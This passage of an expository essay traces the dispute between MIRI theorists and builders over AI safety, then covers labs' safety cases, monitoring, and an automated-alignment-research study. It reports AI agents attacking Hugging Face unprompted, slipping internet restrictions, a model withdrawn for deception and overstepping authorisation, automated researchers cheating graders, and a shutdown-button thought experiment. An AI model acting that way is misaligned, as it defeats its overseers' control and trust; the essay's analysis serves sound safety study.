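Steinhardt answered that an AI meets new situations all the time. A program that relied on a particular web address would break when the address changed, long before it became a superintelligence. Any AI that reached that point would already have to cope well with change. Yudkowsky agreed that these were similar problems at a deep enough level, and said this was why there was any hope at all. He still expected many things to change together at the end.

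Yudkowsky returned to his example of an AI that makes people smile, which he had used against Hibbard. Steinhardt and Amodei objected, much as Hibbard had, that this would be an oddly built machine. Yudkowsky again answered that the AI would know the difference between happiness and a smiley face. This time he added that the programmers were the ones who had misunderstood, because they knew only that its behaviour had made people happy the last 10,000 times.

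Amodei asked whether people should respond to AI's complexity by trying harder to get formal proofs or by relying more on statistics. Steinhardt favoured statistics. Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning, not the outside world, which he thought formal logic described badly. A designer might prove that an AI would keep updating its beliefs sensibly each time it rewrote itself, even though the beliefs remained uncertain. Muehlhauser said engineers who send a robot to Mars use proofs, tests and spare hardware together, and an AI would need all of these and more. Steinhardt didn't object to using proofs as part of this, only to relying on them entirely. He also thought Mars was a poor comparison because so little happens there.

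The most promising way to settle the dispute was transparency, the ability to look inside an AI and see what it was trying to do. Amodei called this the linchpin of the argument. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was much easier too. He wasn't hopeful, because researchers had always tried to make their programs work before trying to understand them. If someone asked an AI to cure malaria, its plan might contain a second, small AI labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought people would catch this by asking the AI what it expected the world to look like in later years, with and without that part. Yudkowsky replied that, as a safety measure, somebody might have forbidden the AI to look more than a year ahead.

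Yudkowsky also accepted that people could perhaps build an AI that answered questions and had no goals. He thought it would take 50 years longer than a Friendly AI, because a system without goals couldn't help to design itself. This was new to Amodei, who had understood him to think such an AI was unsafe or incoherent. The disagreement about tools was now partly about how long they would take to build. Steinhardt pointed out that programmers already had software without goals of its own that helped them write and check programs.

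### The case for mathematicians

MIRI recruited mainly through research workshops, and many of the problems it offered were in mathematical logic. The best known came from Löb's theorem, which prevents an AI from proving that its own proofs are always reliable. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI thought people would have to solve this problem before building a safe AI, but Yudkowsky told him that it might not matter. Yudkowsky valued the problem because he could state it precisely enough for others to work on, and he had found very few like that. It was also a way to start thinking about how an AI could reason about itself.

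Some evidence suggested that this worked. Paul Christiano had developed a new approach to the logic of truth and probability after a workshop in November 2012, and had just presented it at Harvard. But the method selects people for the problems that are easiest to state. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills and was much more interested in how an AI could learn what people want. Yudkowsky agreed that this problem was worth working on but could not state it as precisely.

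Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, so he wanted it to become an academic field like string theory, with many brilliant people working on it around the world. He said MIRI should begin with researchers in Steinhardt's field. This puzzled Muehlhauser, because much of his daily work was trying to get academics interested in the problem. He thought they really disagreed about which academics to approach and how much to publish. Publishing was a concern because knowledge about building a Friendly AI would also help people build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky couldn't see how everyone could come to know how to build a Friendly AI without anyone having known how to build an AGI five years earlier.

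They argued at length about whether other researchers could do the work. Yudkowsky said that people who invented theories of Friendly AI rarely tried to break them the way computer security experts would. He had discarded about ten of his own ideas before arriving at *Creating Friendly AI*, which he now considered crap as well. Karnofsky replied that academics criticise ideas constantly and would do the same here once they took the subject seriously. Amodei asked for an example from outside Friendly AI, since otherwise Yudkowsky was both choosing the subject and judging the answers. Steinhardt advised him not to judge newcomers by what they proposed in their first 100 hours.

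These are good objections. The many bad proposals Yudkowsky had seen came from people who had spent little time on the problem, and he admitted that he had no good theory of why they did badly. He said he would believe that other people had the skill when he saw it. He added that he would not be surprised if Benja Fallenstein, a researcher who had spent many weeks on the problem, started to develop it.

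### Why MIRI would not simply hand over its results

Yudkowsky said at the start that he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with a set of results that would make its AI safe. He thought a safe AGI would have to come from a project that had worked with great care from the beginning and was far more concerned about the danger than any he knew of, though it didn't have to be MIRI. He therefore wanted a community of people who did the research themselves, and was less interested in people who might influence somebody else.

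Karnofsky had started from a similar premise in 2012. He wrote that a programmer reckless enough to release a dangerous agent for the sake of power wouldn't slow down to use a theory of Friendliness. He concluded that the theory was of little use and that people should focus on security measures to stop such programmers. MIRI concluded that careful people had to build the AI. Both responses are reasonable, but MIRI's has the problem that Legg had pointed out in 2008. Muehlhauser said it was quite reasonable to ask how a team at a non-profit could finish before the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky said he didn't really think in those terms.

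Karnofsky thought that governments and scientists would usually cooperate to control a technology once people recognised it as dangerous, so he believed the best plan was to convince AI researchers that the danger was real. Yudkowsky expected governments to understand asteroids and perhaps engineered viruses, but not AI.

Near the end of the transcript in Open Philanthropy's files, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt tried to find a problem they could both work on. Yudkowsky suggested an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI with the goal of building the tallest possible stack of red blocks would have a reason to put its hand in front of the off button, because being switched off would mean a shorter stack. Steinhardt proposed a program that always stops within 1,000 steps of receiving a signal. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the computer, and that an AI with the block-stacking goal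 would build itself another computer without the button. He wanted an AI that reasoned about consequences and still did not interfere with the button.

Steinhardt came to see what Yudkowsky meant and agreed that the problem was important, but thought it was too early to work on it. He would have looked for what made it hard and started with a difficulty that didn't depend on solving many others first. Yudkowsky said he had arrived at the button this way, by breaking down the larger problem of Friendly AI.

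## How later institutions combined safety research with building

The people who met in October 2013 to discuss MIRI's strategy soon went in different directions. Amodei went on to build AI systems. MIRI hired programmers, abandoned much of the research it had hired them for, and began campaigning to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The evidence that these developments continued the early dispute is uneven. Some links appear in documents from the time, some rest on a participant's later account, and others are only plausible.

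### MIRI hires engineers and then changes course

MIRI's technical agenda, as summarised in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, still put theory first. MIRI held that researchers could already do theoretical work that would make it easier to design aligned AI systems smarter than humans. ("Aligned" is the newer word for an AI that pursues what people want.) MIRI wanted agents that were reliable and tolerated errors, but it noted that these would help only if their goals matched human interests, so they would also need a way to learn what to value.

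In the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, MIRI said it was starting new lines of research while continuing its work on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason. MIRI later called 2017 a transitional year because its new projects relied much more on "hands-on programming work". It hired Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in Haskell, a programming language whose programs resemble mathematical definitions. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported three new research staff and expected to reach six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

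MIRI's recruiting would have surprised readers of the seed AI page. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) linked to an update by Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, on its research and on why "more people than you might think" should join. MIRI also held workshops on AI risk for technical people and gave grants to people who wanted to spend three months studying machine learning before moving into AI safety.

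MIRI's programmers were there to help with what Soares called "deconfusion", not to build an AGI. Deconfusion means reaching the point where you can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Before mathematicians defined limits, for instance, a competent person could argue that 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0, 1, or a half. MIRI thought people were still confused about intelligent agents in roughly this way, and that writing programs would help clear up the confusion.

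MIRI also decided to keep new results private by default. This made its programming work a much less useful answer to its critics, because nobody outside MIRI could check the ideas or learn from the failures. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed to meet its hopes. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the ideas were bad or the team had needed more time.

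In January 2024 MIRI published a strategy update that put policy first, public communication second and research third. It considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to agree on an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The clearest short statement of MIRI's position as of 2026 is an undated banner on the website of MIRI (2019), which reads "Do Not Accept the creation of superintelligence".

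This reversed the Institute's 2001 aim, but it follows from the rule in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay that everyone has to wait until the theory is ready. Other people were building anyway, and only governments could make them stop. MIRI had ended up fairly close to Hibbard's view that governments must control the work, though Hibbard had wanted them to license it and MIRI wanted them to forbid it.

The documents show that MIRI changed course twice and include its reasons, which in 2017 were changes in its picture of the "strategic landscape". Years of complaints that it had no code plausibly helped bring in the engineers, but MIRI did not give this as its reason in the 2017 update.

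### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Legg co-founded DeepMind two years after making his race argument. The argument plausibly led to the company, but Legg was interested in building AGI long before he made the argument.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023, Legg said he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind but had found it very hard to hire anyone to work on it. The first person who agreed, in about 2013, would do it only part-time because he feared it would hurt his career. This suggests one advantage of doing safety research inside a company that builds AI, since people who are nervous about the subject can spend part of their time on more respectable work.

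The Singularity Institute seems to have helped DeepMind get started. Cade Metz and colleagues reported in *The New York Times* in December 2023 that Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who invested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a stronger claim on Twitter in February 2023, writing that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and with being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one participant's claim, and Altman may have enjoyed making it because Yudkowsky wanted OpenAI to stop.

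Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This was essentially the race argument Legg had made, but Legg's company, DeepMind, was now one of the rivals. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December, saying it was important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

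OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AGI's effects on society, because advocating policy and safety would not be enough. It also responded to the worry about racing by promising that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This is a generous promise, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough.

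Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in AI close to human level, and that it would be very hard to make progress on them without access to such systems. In 2004, Goertzel had given much the same reason for experimenting on AGI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives another reason for founding Anthropic, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would publish methods that other companies could adopt, attract good staff by behaving responsibly, and push its competitors to do the same. For example, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that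 practice.

Amodei denied that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". His reason therefore differs from Legg's, which was the hope that a careful team would win. Amodei hopes to make the winner more careful, whoever it is. He also admitted the main difficulty, which is that Anthropic can do more to raise others' standards if it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

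The formula from Legg's race argument shows how this could go wrong. Imagine that without Anthropic the chance of a safe outcome would be 0.50. With Anthropic in the race, let its chance of building the first powerful AGI be 0.3 and the chance that its AGI is safe be 0.6, and let its example raise its rivals' chance of safety to 0.52. Then

$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.52 = 0.544.$$

If the extra competition leaves everyone less time and lowers each company's chance of safety by 0.05, the total falls to 0.494, slightly worse than if Anthropic did not exist. These numbers are invented, but they show that a company can be safer than its rivals, improve those rivals, and still do harm by speeding up the field.

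Amodei's story about job candidates is evidence that companies copy one another's safety practices, though he has a stake in that claim. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so the size of its effect on that pace is mostly guesswork. Founding a safer company clearly did not persuade the older ones to leave the race, and there were more competitors after each attempt.

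### Recruiting ordinary engineers

More people also became able to do safety research. In 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents that machine-learning systems might cause. Their example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or switch off its own vision if its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess. For each problem, the paper proposed experiments that researchers could run on the systems available at the time.

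Two of the six authors had argued with Yudkowsky at the 2013 meeting. The meeting may have influenced the paper, but Amodei and Steinhardt already thought safety research should stay close to working systems. Amodei later mentioned the work in *Part 2* as an early attempt to understand AI's risks, without connecting it to MIRI.

Safety research that involved experiments needed engineers to run them. In 2018 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published a guide by Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, on how software engineers could move into machine-learning safety. Andy Jones of Anthropic set a lower bar in his 2021 post *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. He thought that anyone who could write a substantial addition to a major machine-learning library should apply to the safety laboratories straight away. Thousands of programmers could meet that standard, demanding as it is, and they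 could test themselves by trying to write such an addition.

Two programmes that train AI safety researchers teach some of the skills they want, but they expect applicants to know how to program already, and neither expects them to produce new theorems. The Anthropic Fellows Program planned to fund 10 to 15 people in its first cohort, in 2025, to do research for six months. It asked for strong programming skills, especially in Python, and a technical background in a subject like computer science, mathematics or physics, but no previous experience of AI safety. ARENA, a London course of about five weeks for people who want to become alignment research engineers, takes roughly 30 at a time. Applicants need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Participants spend most of the day coding in pairs, building and examining small language models and training programs with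 reinforcement learning.

Jones and the training programmes assume that safety research includes many tasks an able programmer can learn to do. This is closer to what James Miller argued in 2008 than to the search for a few people on whom the world depends. Even if they are right about those tasks, the hardest problems may still be left to a handful of people. Most of the skills involved are also useful for making AI more capable, so a programme that trains a safety engineer may be training someone who will later compete to build AGI.

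Even with more recruits, alignment research had too few people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers were the bottleneck, because the field had far more exciting directions than people to follow them. They built AI agents to do some of the work.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was starting to build the next generation of AI across the industry, which made progress much faster. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

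He had not wanted to slow down in 2023, when others proposed it, because he did not see what anyone would have done with the time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

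This approach combines the build-first and theory-first views by applying them at different times. People build until their systems are similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from, then slow down to study them. The argument is quite good for experimental research. If everyone had stopped for a year in 2023 and then resumed at the old speed, researchers would have had an extra year with weak models but no extra time with strong ones.

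But people could have used that year to pass laws, train inspectors or secure computer networks, none of which requires a model that can deceive anyone. The public deliberation that Amodei himself wants more time for could also have taken place in 2023. A theorist would add that researchers could have spent the year on theory.

His plan also depends on noticing when to slow down, which is when models are capable enough to learn from but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If his estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, this period may be short. Waiting until it starts leaves little time to get competitors to agree.

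Yudkowsky's selfish AI cooperates until it can win. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents misbehaved when they were too weak to avoid being caught, which is what Goertzel would have hoped for from early systems. This counts against the idea that a badly aligned AI will fail silently, with no warning at all. It is much weaker evidence about a more capable AI that understands why the earlier ones were caught. The attack also weakens the assumption in Goertzel's plan that people could study early systems without much danger to anyone outside the laboratory.

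Amodei and the theorists still disagree about how much the behaviour of current models reveals about more powerful ones. In an earlier essay, he had called it a hidden assumption that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter quoted in *On the Adolescence of Technology* answered that it was "a carefully argued conclusion". If it is a conclusion about very powerful AI, the mixed and changeable motives of a weaker model do not refute it, though they should prompt closer scrutiny of the argument's premises.

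Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to coordinate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei did not want to halt training, and in the November sequel he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

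Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His statement is easier to check than Amodei's story about job candidates, but a company gives up very little by agreeing in public.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leading company can gain from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking. Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because an honest person can still overrate a plan that suits his company.

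Embedded evaluators would address part of this, since they could check whether a company keeps its promises, but not whether it has promised enough. In November Amodei outlined laws that would require evaluators, risk assessments and testing, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development. If legislators adopted something like this, companies would no longer make the decision alone, as Hibbard had wanted since 2003.

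### Safety cases before training continues

Two weeks after Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

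A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones that people can check. To argue that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company, a developer might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, that a monitor would detect it if it did, and that somebody could then stop the run in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of deliberate attempts to escape, and one good counterexample can defeat the argument. thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that, the week before the proposal, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot.

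OpenAI's initial guidelines are mostly practical. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, store records of its actions where it cannot alter them, and use a monitor that automatically pauses a run before harm occurs. Automatic graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest. Developers should also track whether models realise they are being tested and stop if this happens too often, a rule aimed at something like Yudkowsky's silent failure.

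The proposal resembles Emerson's 2004 promise to wait for a proof before starting any dangerous project, though this resemblance is an inference and doesn't show that the promise influenced the proposal. The differences are also large. OpenAI's condition applies to continuing a run, so the building has already begun, and it requires evidence rather than proof. It covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

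OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Loosemore would have recognised this difficulty. If new behaviour appears at each level, evidence from one model may not apply to the next, and the developer must keep rewriting the safety case during training.

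OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, by 18 November, the company had introduced safety cases and its new requirements were slowing releases. It had cut its training clusters off from the live internet and directed its strongest models to try to escape. It relied on several layers of protection so that if one failed, others might still prevent harm.

The value of the layers depends on whether they fail separately. If the sandbox fails 2% of the time, monitoring 5% and alignment 10%, and these failures are independent, all three fail together once in 10,000 times. But there might be a 5% chance that the model has learned to hide its intentions, which would defeat the monitoring and the alignment tests together. The figure then becomes

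$$0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011,$$

or about once in 900. A safety case should therefore include an argument that one kind of deception would not defeat several layers, and that is harder to test than any single layer.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model for long tasks had exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It took this as support for releasing systems gradually and learning from each stage. The episode is a good example of what builders can discover that theorists might not think of. It is also a reason for caution about safety cases, since one written just before the internal use would have relied on the tests that missed the failures.

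A safety rule matters most when it stops a company from doing something it wants to do. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. This was a real sacrifice, although Altman called it part of the normal course of business. Users don't want a deceptive assistant either, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a profitable model that seemed dangerous only in the long run. OpenAI's safety group and a committee of its foundation's board may review these decisions, but neither is fully independent of the company. The blogger thezvi was unsure the plan would be enough, but thought fully carrying it out would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

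OpenAI adopted one rule close to Yudkowsky's from 2008. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". The early theorists' seed AI would have improved itself in just this way. Goertzel had also wanted a theory before anyone let an AI improve itself without limit, so this may be the widest stated agreement on the whole subject. The rule leaves open how much self-improvement a company may allow while people remain nominally in charge.

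### An experiment with automated researchers

If safety research can't keep up with AI, one option is to have AI do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Their August 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covers ten known faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions (sycophancy) and compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks).

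For each fault, the researchers chose a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the small model, and wrote up the proposal before seeing any results. It had about 30 minutes to train the model on one processor, then saw its score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results but not the test questions, and they could not have the small model imitate a better one.

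The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the new training achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap. The researchers combined scores from several tests using the geometric mean, which gives a lower result when the scores are uneven. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of about 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, so an agent could not do well by fixing two versions of a fault and neglecting the third.

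The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are stronger evidence than high scores on the original tests, because an agent might have found a trick that worked only on those tests.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. But the researchers could not see a result and try again, which is most of what a researcher does, and Chen and colleagues did not treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods have measurement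 errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 8 points above its true performance.

In the summary of *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic reports that its agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for people. The human result is easy to misread because the 20% is the average for six researchers, while the 85% comes from the agents' best methods. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that one researcher's untested idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. That researcher might well have caught up with a second attempt.

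The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Giving them a human idea to start from did not improve their results. People in the early dispute over who was fit to do this work had assumed that the candidates were human, and that assumption may soon be out of date for well-defined faults.

The methods had side effects that the study's tests were too small to detect reliably. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points could still pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. If scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, and the cases were independent, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times.

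In the main experiment, a strong AI corrected much weaker ones. People will eventually want weaker AIs to correct stronger ones, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index. Sonnet also spent the 60 hours improving scores on the same kind of audit used to measure the result, so the 65% probably overstates its success a little.

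Some of the automated researchers cheated. A monitor caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of them, the researchers reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating because the model still tended to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, though a future model might not.

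Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to faults that people can already measure. They warn that some faults may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test, which would leave the agents with nothing to improve. One such fault would be behaving well only until it was safe to stop. An AI with this fault would already do well on all ten sets of tests, and five agents with 48 hours would find very little to fix. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers to improve the tests, including methods for looking inside an AI and for catching one that is only pretending to be aligned. People would then have to judge whether the new tests worked without knowing whether the AI that designed them was pretending too.
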